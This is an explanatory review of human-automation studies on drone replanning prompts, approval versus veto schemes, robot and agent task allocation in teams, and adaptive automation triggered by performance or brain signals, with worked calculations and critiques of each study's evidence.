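Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested the effect of prompting operators more often. After about half an hour of training, 31 people each completed three ten-minute sessions. The green button and a sound prompted them to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. The planner could typically produce a new plan every ten seconds, so the researchers held most plans back.

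Rapid replanning raised workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. About 35% of participants said in surveys that the planner frustrated them. Only nine of the 31 consistently looked at new plans when prompted, and they performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly when they chose increased their own workload, and their vehicles accomplished less.

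The nine operators followed the prompts but changed about 30% of the planner's proposals. Cummings, How and colleagues compared them with a single "perfectly obedient" operator, who approved every plan at once and never created a search task. The nine covered up to 30% more area and found up to 50% more targets. When prompts came every 120 seconds, they no longer covered more area but still found over 20% more targets. They did no better at destroying hostile targets, and the researchers detected no human improvement in tracking, which the planner already did well.

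These results show that a person can improve on a planner's choice of where to search. But the 50% figure compares the best third of the participants with someone who was not allowed to help. Some of the gain may have come from the extra search tasks rather than from editing plans. It is also unclear whether following the prompts improved performance or more capable operators had more time to follow them.

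Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let 29 operators set the prompting interval. Operators could use an on-screen dial to choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn prompts off. Each operator did three 15-minute sessions, one with the interval initially set to 30 seconds, one to 45 and one to 120.

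Operators used the dial in 62% of sessions, but its starting value strongly influenced their settings. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120. Operators found fewer targets and tracked them less well in sessions that started at 30 seconds. Unlike in the earlier experiment, workload did not differ significantly between the starting values, so the dial may have helped operators control how busy they were, but it did not improve performance overall.

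The starting value had no significant effect on how often, on average, operators opened the new plans. If they replanned about equally often, the alerts themselves may have distracted them in the sessions that began with frequent prompts. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, also found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking, so the best interval may depend on the team's goal.

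### When a suggestion saves no time

A suggestion takes time to handle. Suppose that an operator needs d seconds to make a plan by hand, n seconds to notice a suggestion and turn to it, and c seconds to check it. If the operator rejects a share q of suggestions and then plans by hand, each suggestion takes n + c + qd seconds on average. It saves time only if:

n + c < (1 − q)d

If planning by hand takes 40 seconds and the operator rejects 30% of suggestions, noticing and checking one must take less than 28 seconds for suggestions to save time. If the operator can only check a plan by working it out again, checking takes as long as planning by hand, so handling the suggestion always takes longer than doing the task. The operator will then either waste time or approve plans without checking them. OPS-USERS partly avoided this problem by asking the operator to approve the list of tasks and leaving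 the routes to the vehicles.

Even quick checks add up. If handling a prompt takes 12 seconds, prompts every 30 seconds take up 40% of the operator's time, while prompts every 120 seconds take up 10%. Suppose that other work already takes 35%. With the faster prompts the operator would be busy 75% of the time, above the level of 70% at which earlier research had found that performance can drop significantly. (The nine operators who followed the prompts were busy 44% of the time on average, not counting time spent watching the screen.)

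A suggestion that takes longer than manual planning may still be worth having if it contains a good idea the operator would have missed, but the improvement has to be large enough. Cummings, How and colleagues point out that a planner will treat a plan that scores 1% higher as better, although the operator may be quite satisfied with the current one. The 10% threshold for the green button was a simple way to avoid interrupting the operator for such small gains, but in the experiment the prompts came at fixed intervals.

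### Telling the planner what matters

Editing every plan is tiresome if the planner keeps making the same mistake. The operator can instead change the planner's objective function, the formula it uses to score plans. Suppose that plan A scores 8 for searching new ground and 3 for tracking known targets, while plan B scores 4 and 6. With equal weights, A wins by 5.5 to 5. If the operator sets the planner to consider only tracking, B wins by 6 to 3, and the planner will suggest plans like B until the operator changes the setting again.

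Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested two versions of this idea in the MIT simulation. One let operators choose a single objective at a time, and the other let them choose any combination, with each chosen objective weighted equally. Operators rated their performance and confidence highest when they could combine objectives. They also had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and needed to change settings less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

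The lack of a performance gain may partly reflect what researchers measure. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned missions with a similar tool. The instructions encouraged them to hit valuable targets quickly, and by that standard they made the best plans with a version that did not let them change the weights. But the participants had also been considering risk and distance. An operator's judgment can differ from a planner's score because the operator is mistaken or because the score omits something important.

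### Adjusting trust before the mission

The operators in these studies differed widely in how much they relied on the planner. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tried to change this by priming three groups of operators to have different levels of trust before their simulated missions. The priming changed the operators' initial trust and how it developed during the mission. Operators who often played video games were more likely to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed towards lower trust achieved 10% better system performance than gamers primed towards higher trust.

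This seems at odds with Cummings, Clare and Hart's finding that participants with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better. Both results make sense if operators must look at new plans promptly and reject the bad ones to perform well. Gamers may be good at looking at plans promptly but need a warning to reject the bad ones.

Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, had built a computer model of how trust, workload and performance affect one another. The model accurately predicted the effect of the priming, which makes a chance result less likely. However, lowering trust would probably harm a group that already ignored the planner, as many of the 31 participants in the first experiment did. Later researchers have tried to influence operators' reliance as they work by choosing which suggestions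 to make.

### Approval or veto

In all these MIT experiments, the operator had to approve each new plan. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared this approach, called management by consent, with manual control and management by exception, while varying the number of simulated vehicles and the reliability of the decision aid. According to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

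In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe Ruff's work more cautiously. They report that consent did better than manual control, but that the results for exception were mixed because a later study found no difference. They also object that Ruff's team applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and mission decisions together, which makes it hard to tell where the automation helped.

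In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell automated the flying completely, kept the level of help with navigation constant, and varied only the help with the mission schedule. Twelve people, a mix of students and military personnel, each supervised four armed drones in two half-hour sessions. There were four versions of the display:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
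- the timeline with busy periods highlighted and a suggested change to relieve them
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action

Operators who received suggestions spent too much effort trying to perfect the whole schedule. The suggestions may have encouraged this, since each one solved a single conflict and could create another later. Operators with the veto showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking the facts. The evidence is thin, with 12 participants and four displays, but the veto case shows that the time available matters a great deal.

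The veto box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action. If checking a target takes ten seconds and all four drones prepare to fire at the same moment, the operator can check only three before the fourth fires. Even with one drone, the operator may be busy with something else. If operators take 20 seconds on average to respond, and are equally likely to respond in any second, the chance that they miss a 30-second window is e^(−30/20), or about 22%.

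A veto gives the operator a real choice only if the operator has time to notice the message, deal with anything ahead of it, understand the proposed action and stop it. If the veto window is shorter than that, the agent is in practice taking the task. Under management by consent, the fourth drone would miss its time slot because the same operator would be too busy to approve the action. That may also do harm, but a missed strike is easier to correct than a strike on the wrong target.

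### Choosing how much explanation to see

An explanation could make a suggestion quicker to check, but it gives the operator more to read. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, asked whether operators should decide how much explanation they get. Students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each measure and how it calculated the scores, so a careful reader could spot a missing or miscalculated factor.

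In the first experiment, 73 students worked with the two displays in random order for 100 missions, and chose the display themselves for 50 missions. The table shows how often they accepted correct advice and how strongly they tended to agree with the software in general. A more negative number on the second measure means a stronger tendency to agree.

| Explanation | Correct advice accepted | Tendency to agree |
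|---|---|---|
| Always basic | 88% | −0.30 |
| Always fuller | 92% | −0.48 |
| Student's choice | 91% | −0.42 |

The fuller display mainly made the students more likely to agree with the advice. They did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad, or at rejecting wrong advice. The higher acceptance rates don't by themselves show an improvement, because someone who agrees with everything will accept all the wrong advice as well as all the correct advice.

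Participants chose the fuller display for 39% of missions, although it took no extra time to load. Twelve of the 73 never chose it and four always did. They chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but a higher penalty for mistakes did not significantly affect how often they chose it. They rated their workload higher in the part where they had the choice.

Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that mixing the two displays had made it hard for students to learn to use the fuller one, so they ran a second experiment with 88 new students and a separate block of missions for each condition. These students chose the fuller display 43% of the time, which brought the figure across both experiments to 41%. Students were again no more accurate when they could choose the display than when it was fixed.

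Explanations can still help. When the team combined these results with its earlier studies of similar tasks, a fixed, fuller explanation improved accuracy, shortened decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. The case for letting operators choose is weaker. Like the prompting dial, it gives them another decision to make, and they may not know when they most need help.

### What students in a simulator can show

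A simulation is well suited to comparing designs because researchers can give the same people prompts at different intervals and know where every hidden target is. It is much less useful for predicting how many drones a professional could supervise on a real mission. In the MIT experiment with 31 participants, nothing could destroy the vehicles, the planner did not have to deal with breakdowns or uncertainty about the vehicles' condition, and a wrong decision had no consequences outside the laboratory.

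Participants in the dial experiment were under 24 on average, and about a third had military experience. In the earlier experiment, people with military experience viewed uncrewed vehicles more negatively, and none of the nine people who followed the prompts had such experience. Professional operators might therefore ignore the planner more often than the average participant did.

In one study by Porat and colleagues, five reservists with four to seven years' experience operating drones monitored the condition of five simulated drones using a paper checklist. They found the work exhausting within an hour, which a ten-minute session could not have shown. Displaying all the drones' data at once and marking abnormal values cut the time needed to check one drone from five minutes to two. With only five participants, this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a better display can make checking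 much faster.

In 2011, Cummings, How and colleagues expected people to keep identifying targets for the near future, because automatic recognition had made little progress. That expectation is now out of date, as is the entry on pattern recognition in Fitts's list. The MIT planner could not read the messages in the operator's chat window, so new intelligence affected its plans only after the operator added a task or changed a priority. An agent that uses a large language model can read such messages and propose the task itself.

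How much operators improved on the old planner is therefore a poor guide to how much they would add today. The findings about prompts and workload may stay valid longer, because people still need time to read and check a plan. A planner that finds improvements more often will interrupt the operator more often, unless its designers raise the threshold for showing a new plan.

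## A robot that assigns the work in an assembly team

The MIT drone planner could only propose a list of tasks for the operator to approve or reject. In a later MIT experiment, a robot assigned work to the people on its team without needing anyone's approval. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) reports that most participants preferred to leave the allocation to the robot, although the researchers had expected people to want some control over it.

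### Eight Lego kits and three workers

Each team had a participant, a wheeled robot called the PR2, and a human assistant played by an experimenter. They assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts. To fetch a kit, a team member went to one of two inspection stations, checked that no parts were missing and carried the kit to the building area. The participant and the assistant could both fetch and build kits, but the robot could only fetch them, and it took two minutes per kit, much longer than most people.

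The researchers added rules like those in a factory. Only one worker could use a station at a time, the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and one kit had to be complete before anyone could fetch a certain other kit. With three possible fetchers and two possible builders for each kit, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways to allocate the work, not counting the order of the tasks.

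Participants first fetched and built every kit themselves while the researchers timed them. They then worked under each of three arrangements, in an order balanced across participants:

- The participant allocated all 16 tasks, using a list of expected times and a blank sheet of paper.
- The participant chose only their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- The robot allocated everything, which is direct assignment.

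Under all three arrangements, the robot put the tasks in order and its software signaled each worker when to start, so even a participant who allocated every task did not control the whole schedule. The planning software looked for an allocation that spread the work evenly, found a workable order for the tasks, and repeated this 25 times before choosing the best schedule.

### Six minutes saved, mostly on planning

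The researchers recruited 24 people around a university campus. The table shows their average times in seconds.

| Who allocated the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Assembly was significantly faster when the robot allocated everything than under either of the other arrangements. The robot saved nearly six minutes compared with a participant who planned alone, but almost five of those minutes came from planning and only about one from assembly. Practice sped up assembly by a similar amount, as participants' third assembly took 66 seconds less than their first on average. Participants allocated the whole team's work only once, so they had no such practice at planning. Someone who planned the same job every morning would probably need much less than five minutes.

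Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the tasks, less willing when they shared the allocation, and least willing when they allocated everything themselves. All three differences were significant (p ≤ 0.001). Gombolay and colleagues had predicted that people would like partial control best and having no control least. The researchers had not told participants their times, so the ratings were not simply a reaction to the results. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

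Participants who allocated work also gave themselves 11% to 12% more of it than the robot would have given them. The researchers link this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. Participants' idle time was not significantly related to which arrangement they preferred.

The experiment did not test an arrangement in which the robot proposed a complete allocation and the participant could change it. Some participants asked for something similar, in case they became bored or overwhelmed. The results favour direct assignment over planning on paper, but they don't show that it is better than a good suggestion.

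### A person in the robot's place

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 24 other participants and a person in the robot's role. This person could only fetch, and worked at the robot's slow pace. To explain the delay, the experimenters said that both kinds of co-leader had to do an extra check. The person pretended to plan with pen and paper while the experimenters ran the same software as before. Any difference in the ratings therefore came from who seemed to be planning, not from the quality of the plans.

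Participants felt that the human co-leader liked, appreciated and understood them more than the robot did, and they rated mutual trust and respect higher with the human. In the human team, the division of authority significantly affected the answers to only two of the 21 questions asked after each round, both about the team's performance. Giving the robot more authority, however, improved the ratings on many questions. This may be because the robot needed two minutes to fetch a kit and didn't seem very useful unless it also did the planning.

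When participants chose only their own tasks, they also took about 12% more work than the software would have given them if their co-leader was a robot, and about 11% less if it was a person. An agent could therefore misjudge how much work people want if it learns this from how they behave with human colleagues.

Gombolay and colleagues recommended giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. This fits Ali and colleagues' rule that a robot may plausibly allocate tasks in a well-defined setting. The Lego task was very well defined, with known times and fixed rules, and a poor plan had no serious consequences.

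### Longer jobs, skilled workers and work that matters

The participants were students and young professionals who worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session. A person can easily tolerate a robot that always assigns them the fetching for a quarter of an hour, but could resign over it after a year. The researchers pointed out that factory workers may have stronger preferences, and that the participants had no reason to fear that a robot would replace them.

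Skilled workers may also plan better. The participants had learned the job that day, so they knew little that the software did not. The researchers cite a study of aircraft carrier decks in which experienced operators using rules of thumb sometimes produced better plans than optimization software. An experienced assembler may know that one colleague has a sore shoulder or that a certain batch of parts tends to jam. If the robot's allocation is final, the team cannot use that knowledge.

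People also want to do some work for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of people's preferences for AI agents, cites evidence that people feel less ownership of text they publish if AI wrote it for them, and suggests that delegation can make an activity less valuable to someone even when the result is good. Few of the assembly participants probably cared who built the third Lego kit, but a researcher may care a great deal if an agent takes the interesting analysis and assigns them the data entry.

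### Losing track of the team

The group's later experiments showed a disadvantage of direct assignment even in the Lego task. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues tested situation awareness under the same three arrangements, with different people in each (*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, 2017). Everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenters stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing, had done and would do next. They also asked who would take over if the robot became unavailable.

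The score counted every task that a participant named wrongly or missed, so answering "building kit A" when the assistant was fetching kit B counted as two errors. The more authority the robot had over the schedule, the less participants knew about what their team was doing. Participants who had no part in making the plan still knew less after reading it for three minutes.

This matters most when the robot breaks down and someone has to reorganize the work. Suppose having the robot assign the work saves 347 seconds per job, as in the table, but a breakdown takes an hour longer to sort out because nobody knows the plan. The robot then saves time overall only if it breaks down in fewer than about 10% of jobs. The hour is an invented figure, but the same calculation would apply in a real factory.

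Two further experiments dealt with preferences. In one, the robot asked 18 participants whether they would rather fetch or build, and 14 chose building. The software then produced schedules of about the same length that followed the participant's preference, ignored it or went against it. In the other, the researchers also varied how busy participants were. People were usually willing to give up the tasks they preferred when that was better for the team. Giving them those tasks could make the teamwork worse if it left them idle for longer. Their impression of the team's efficiency also varied with their workload and the tasks they got, although the schedules took about equally long.

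These findings support direct assignment, but the only preference involved was between fetching and building Lego kits. They also suggest that an agent should check how long a person will have to wait for a preferred task before treating it as a benefit.

It may also matter that the agent was a physical robot. In a doctoral thesis, Gombolay (2017) reported that experts trusted and relied on scheduling software more appropriately when it worked through a robot than when it ran on a computer.

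### Learning what a partner can do

The Lego robot had data on how fast each participant worked from the training round. Abuhaimed and Sen, in *Effective Task Allocation in Ad Hoc Human-Agent Teams* (2022), studied teams in which the allocator had to learn this while the team worked. They built an online task board called CHATboard and recruited 130 people, each paired with one software agent for four rounds. The person allocated the tasks in half of the teams, and the agent did so in the other half.

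Every round had 32 tasks of four types: identifying a language, a landmark or an event, and solving a word puzzle. Each partner had to do half of the tasks. The software simulated the agent's work by drawing a random result for each task, using a fixed probability of success for that type.

When the agent assigned the work, it asked the person how confident they were at each type of task, then split every type equally in the first round to test those answers. After each round, it updated its estimate for each type the person had worked on, giving 60% weight to the old estimate and 40% to the latest result. For example, people rated themselves at 63% on average for identifying languages but got 78% right. An estimate that started at 0.63 would rise to 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.69 after one round with that result. From the second round on, the agent used these estimates to solve an assignment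 problem.

| Share of tasks completed correctly | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person allocates | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Agent allocates | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The agent did worse than human allocators in the first round because it was still testing its partner. It made up the difference in the second, averaging 0.675 over the two rounds against their 0.665. For a single job with a new partner, letting the person allocate would have been better.

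People misjudged their own ability, tending to underestimate themselves at languages, landmarks and word puzzles and to overestimate themselves at the hardest type, identifying events. The agent also gave people more tasks of the types they later said they liked, although it had not asked about their preferences. Perhaps people like what they are good at. If so, an agent that allocates by ability will often satisfy preferences by accident, but it will not suit someone who wants to practise a weak skill.

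### Images that an AI hands to people

Poor self-knowledge may also explain a result from image classification. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, found that an AI alone outperformed people alone, and that the two together could do better still, but only when the AI decided which images to pass to people. There was no improvement when people decided which images to pass to the AI. An earlier working paper on the study, co-written by Gupta (2019), found no sign that people were avoiding the algorithm. People tried to follow the delegation strategy they were given, but could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong.

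Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people feel about receiving work this way. They trained a model on distorted photographs of bears, boats, aeroplanes and other things. For each image, the model estimated its own chance of being right and a person's, and passed the image on if the person's chance was higher. They divided 196 people into three groups. One group classified images passed on by the AI and knew it, another classified the same kind of images without knowing that the AI had chosen them, and the third classified a random selection.

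Both groups with images from the AI did better and were more satisfied than the group with random images. Higher self-efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can do a task successfully, explained the gains in both performance and satisfaction. Knowing that an AI had chosen their work made no difference. The human-AI teams also did better than either people or the AI alone.

That last result means that people did not mind an AI managing them, at least for a short classification job. It also means that they gained nothing from the management itself. They were happier because they had images they could classify, and a human supervisor who selected images equally well might have had the same effect. No group chose its own images, so the study compares good assignment with random assignment and does not show how people would have felt about choosing for themselves.

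### Which person should help the robot?

An agent may also have to choose between two people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026), a nursing robot collected medicines from shelves and sometimes got stuck, for example because one box hid another. It could ask for help from a local operator in the same room or a remote operator at a screen. Both were solving Sudoku puzzles, which they had to interrupt when the robot assigned them a failure.

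The software estimated each operator's abilities much as Ali and colleagues' method does, and scored both operators for every new failure:

expected reward = fit × (speed reward − share of past repair time)

Fit measures how well the operator's abilities meet the demands of the failure. The speed reward is higher for operators who have worked quickly in the past, especially if the failure is urgent. Suppose the local operator has a perfect fit of 1 and a speed reward of 0.85, but has already done 70% of the repair work. The local operator's score is 1 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.15. A remote operator who has a fit of 0.9 and a speed reward of 0.68, and has done 30% of the work, scores 0.9 × (0.68 − 0.30) = 0.34. The robot therefore calls the remote operator, although the local one would be faster.

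Twenty people took part in pairs. Compared with random assignment, the method raised the share of failures that the team fixed in time from 69% to 85%, and cut the time to complete the robot's whole task from 633 to 572 seconds. The difference between the two operators' repair times shrank from 132 to 34 seconds. Participants solved Sudokus at about the same rate under both methods.

Random assignment is a weak baseline because it sometimes sends a remote operator a box that only someone in the room can lift. Local operators fixed nearly every failure in time under both methods, while remote operators fixed 55% in time even with the new one. Sending every failure to the local operator might therefore have produced a higher success rate, though it would have constantly interrupted one person. Genua and colleagues did not test this rule or report ratings of how operators felt about the assignments.

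### Letting the person choose freely

*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that reversed the usual order of decisions. The person started on any task they liked, and the robot chose among the tasks that remained. The person could also tell the robot what they wanted, for example "Do the upper part of the tree", and a large language model turned such requests into numbers.

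The robot scored each task by multiplying several terms, then chose the task with the lowest score above zero. A zero ruled a task out, perhaps because someone had already done it or another piece had to come first. The preference term was 0.01 for a task the person wanted the robot to do, 100 for one the person wanted to keep, and 1 if they had said nothing. The distance term was highest, at 1, for the object closest to the person's hand, so the robot tended to leave nearby objects to the person. In this invented example, the person has asked the robot to do the head and an arm of a figure, and wants to do the treetop themselves.

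| Piece | Possible now | Preference | Distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Arm | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Foot | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Treetop | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

The robot takes the head. Without the request, it would have chosen the foot, which is farthest from the person. The robot cannot choose the arm, however much the person wants it, because the arm has to wait for another piece. If the terms were added instead of multiplied, the arm's zero would make it seem a better choice. Merlo and colleagues point out that multiplication also means the designer doesn't have to choose weights for a sum. Someone still had to choose the values 0.01 and 100, however.

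Another term multiplies a piece's cost by 0.001 if the person puts it in the wrong place. In the example, a misplaced treetop would have a cost of 0.05, less than the foot, so the robot could correct it next once the head was in place. It would do this without asking, even though the person had reserved that piece. The researchers demonstrated the correction of a misplaced foot in a pilot run with one expert.

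In the main experiment, 14 students and staff members assembled two flat figures, a person and a tree, from 14 coloured pieces. Each did this once with free choice and spoken preferences, and once with the robot's system assigning tasks to both partners. Twelve preferred free choice, one preferred the assigned tasks and one had no preference. With free choice, participants found the robot's actions clearer and more predictable, felt less frustrated, finished sooner and spent less time idle. These differences were all significant, but a slight increase in mental demand was not.

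When participants could choose, the team finished sooner partly because the person did more of the work. These participants placed 8.7 pieces on average, while the assigning system always gave each partner seven, and the robot set the pace. The system also assigned tasks mainly by distance and, unlike the Lego robot, did not search for a fast schedule. Free choice and spoken requests were tested together, so the study cannot show which of them people valued more. An experimenter, rather than the camera system, recognized which pieces participants had placed.

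Participants in the two experiments wanted opposite things, but control also meant something different in each. In the Lego experiment it meant working out a plan from a list of times before anyone could start, while in the figure experiment it meant picking up the next piece. People may be glad to hand over the planning and still resent losing the choice of what to do next. An agent could allow for this by planning its own work around whatever the person chooses to do, provided that the tasks suit both partners about equally well and that a poor choice does little harm.

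## Automation that takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded

An operator who has already fallen behind gains little from being free to choose the next task. Adaptive automation can instead take over a task without waiting for the operator to ask. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested this with people who supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle while doing several other tasks.

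### Four jobs in five minutes

Sixteen young adults carried out simulated reconnaissance missions of five minutes each. In every mission they had to:

- identify 20 possible targets in the aircraft's camera view, each within six seconds
- send the ground vehicle on, or around an obstacle, each of the seven times it stopped
- acknowledge messages with their own call sign, and answer questions such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector
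- press the space bar when they noticed that an icon on the map had moved, which happened eight times

People often miss changes, such as an icon moving, when their attention is elsewhere. In an earlier experiment without any aid, 16 other participants noticed 35% of the moves that occurred while they were working on the aircraft's targets, and only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore used the icons to continuously test how well an operator was keeping up.

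Halfway through the mission, after four icons had moved, the software checked how many of the moves the operator had noticed. If it was fewer than half, target recognition software took over identifying targets until the mission ended. A message announced the change but did not ask for approval. The operator still needed to keep track of the results, because they had to choose a route for a platoon at the end of the mission.

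The same people also did missions with no aid and missions with a fixed aid that took over at the halfway point regardless of their score. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the mission.

| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

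Both aids helped. Operators were significantly better at noticing changes and had significantly lower workload with the adaptive aid than with the fixed one, but their situation awareness was not significantly better. The researchers measured situation awareness with only two questions in each half of a mission.

However, something other than adaptation, perhaps chance, must explain most of the difference between the two aids. The adaptive aid came on in 60 of its 64 missions. In those 60, it came on at the same moment as the fixed aid, did the same work and stayed on for as long. Even if operators had noticed every icon move in the other four missions, the average would have risen only from 43% to about 46%. The experiment is good evidence that taking a task from busy people helps them with their other tasks, but weak evidence that the timing should depend on how each person is doing.

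### What can trigger a takeover

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list four kinds of trigger: critical events, measured performance, physiological signals and a model of the operator. Designers can also combine them. (Some later robots respond to the operator's trust instead.)

A critical event is something in the outside world that usually makes the work harder. In one study that the three researchers describe, military air traffic controllers had a tool for planning descents that came on only when traffic was heavy. Their pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload than when the tool was always on. But the designer has to foresee the event, and the trigger doesn't depend on how well the operator is coping. In the search for the lost person, if low batteries on two drones trigger a takeover,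 the automation will take the task from an expert as readily as from a beginner.

A model predicts when a typical operator will struggle. The fixed aid in the 2009 experiment worked this way, coming on when the researchers expected people to need it. This kind of trigger is the same for every operator, which did little harm in that experiment because almost everyone was struggling.

Measured performance differs from person to person, but it takes time to collect. Four icon moves are a small sample. An operator who notices each move with a probability of 50% will notice at most one of the four in 31% of missions, and will then lose a task to the automation despite being exactly at the required standard. One who notices only 25% of moves will still pass in 26% of missions. A longer test would misjudge fewer operators, but they would have to struggle for longer before help came. Parasuraman,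 Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, and that an extra task added only to measure the operator increases a busy person's workload.

The small sample also affects another of the 2009 results. Three operators did well enough in the first half of an easier mission to go without the adaptive aid. In the second half, they noticed no more icon moves than the 13 who received it, and Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the aid had raised the weaker operators to the level of the stronger ones. But people selected for a high score on four events will usually do less well on the next four, so the gap between the groups would probably have narrowed even without the aid.

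### A tally that operators can mislead

Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, describes a trigger based on response times across several tasks. The operator supervised a group of simulated drones, and the software compared the time taken for each task with an expected range, such as 8 to 11 seconds for checking a drone's condition. A slow response added one point to a tally, and a fast one removed a point. The tally started at 2. The software raised the level of automation for analysing images when the tally reached 5 and lowered it when the tally reached 0.

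In an earlier study with this kind of trigger, one participant reported rushing through the drone checks because they were easier than the images. Because the trigger measured performance on the drone checks, the fast responses kept the automation at a low level, as if the operator were coping well, while the other tasks suffered.

Miller tried to fix this by giving the tasks different weights. Noticing an intruding aircraft counted for 5 points and planning work for 6, while image analysis and drone checks still counted for 1. The tally now started at 4 and had limits of 0 and 8. In an experiment with 32 volunteers, the weights made no significant difference to overall performance, but the volunteers who had the weights found the automation's changes significantly less surprising.

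It is also unclear whether performance triggers work because they respond to performance. Miller reports that in an earlier experiment in the same simulation, such a trigger improved performance on all types of task compared with a fixed level of automation. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, suspected that changing the level of automation might simply have kept people attentive. They changed the level according to performance for one group and at set times for another, and found no significant difference in performance.

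This does not prove that the two triggers are equally good, especially as the level changed significantly more often in the group with the performance trigger. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up in which each person with timed changes would be paired with someone in the performance-trigger group and get the changes at the same moments as their partner. Given this result and the 60 near-identical missions in the 2009 experiment, there is little firm evidence that changing the level in response to an individual's performance is better than changing it on a sensible timetable.

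### Measuring workload from brain activity

Physiological signals are available continuously and may show rising workload before performance drops. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested this with 12 air traffic control students who were finishing three years of training in Toulouse. The students wore electrodes on their scalps while they managed simulated traffic. As mental work gets harder, theta waves at the front of the head tend to get stronger, and alpha waves further back tend to get weaker. The software used this pattern as follows:

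1. Each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. The software learned which features of the theta and alpha waves best separated the two for that student.
2. During the test, it calculated a score from each two-second stretch of signal. The score was y = Σ wᵢfᵢ + b, where fᵢ is the strength of a feature, wᵢ is its learned weight and b is a constant.
3. It averaged the scores over the past 30 seconds.
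4. The aid came on when this average rose above the student's personal threshold and went off when it fell below.

The aid changed the radar screen and left control of the aircraft to the student. It hid less urgent alerts and any aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio, and made collision warnings easier to notice. This is a milder step than taking over a task, although the software still determines which aircraft the controller sees.

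Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aid available and one without. Both scenarios began with easy traffic and ended with hard traffic. The aid came on significantly more often in the hard part (p = 0.04). In that part, the brain-based workload score was lower when the aid was available (p = 0.04). Over the whole scenario, the students reacted faster with the aid available (p = 0.045). They also rated their workload lower, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

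These results are promising but may not hold up. The same brain score triggered the aid and was the main evidence that it worked, and a screen with fewer objects might change the score for reasons other than lower workload. Aricò and colleagues also did not test leaving the simpler screen on all the time, and students might have done just as well that way.

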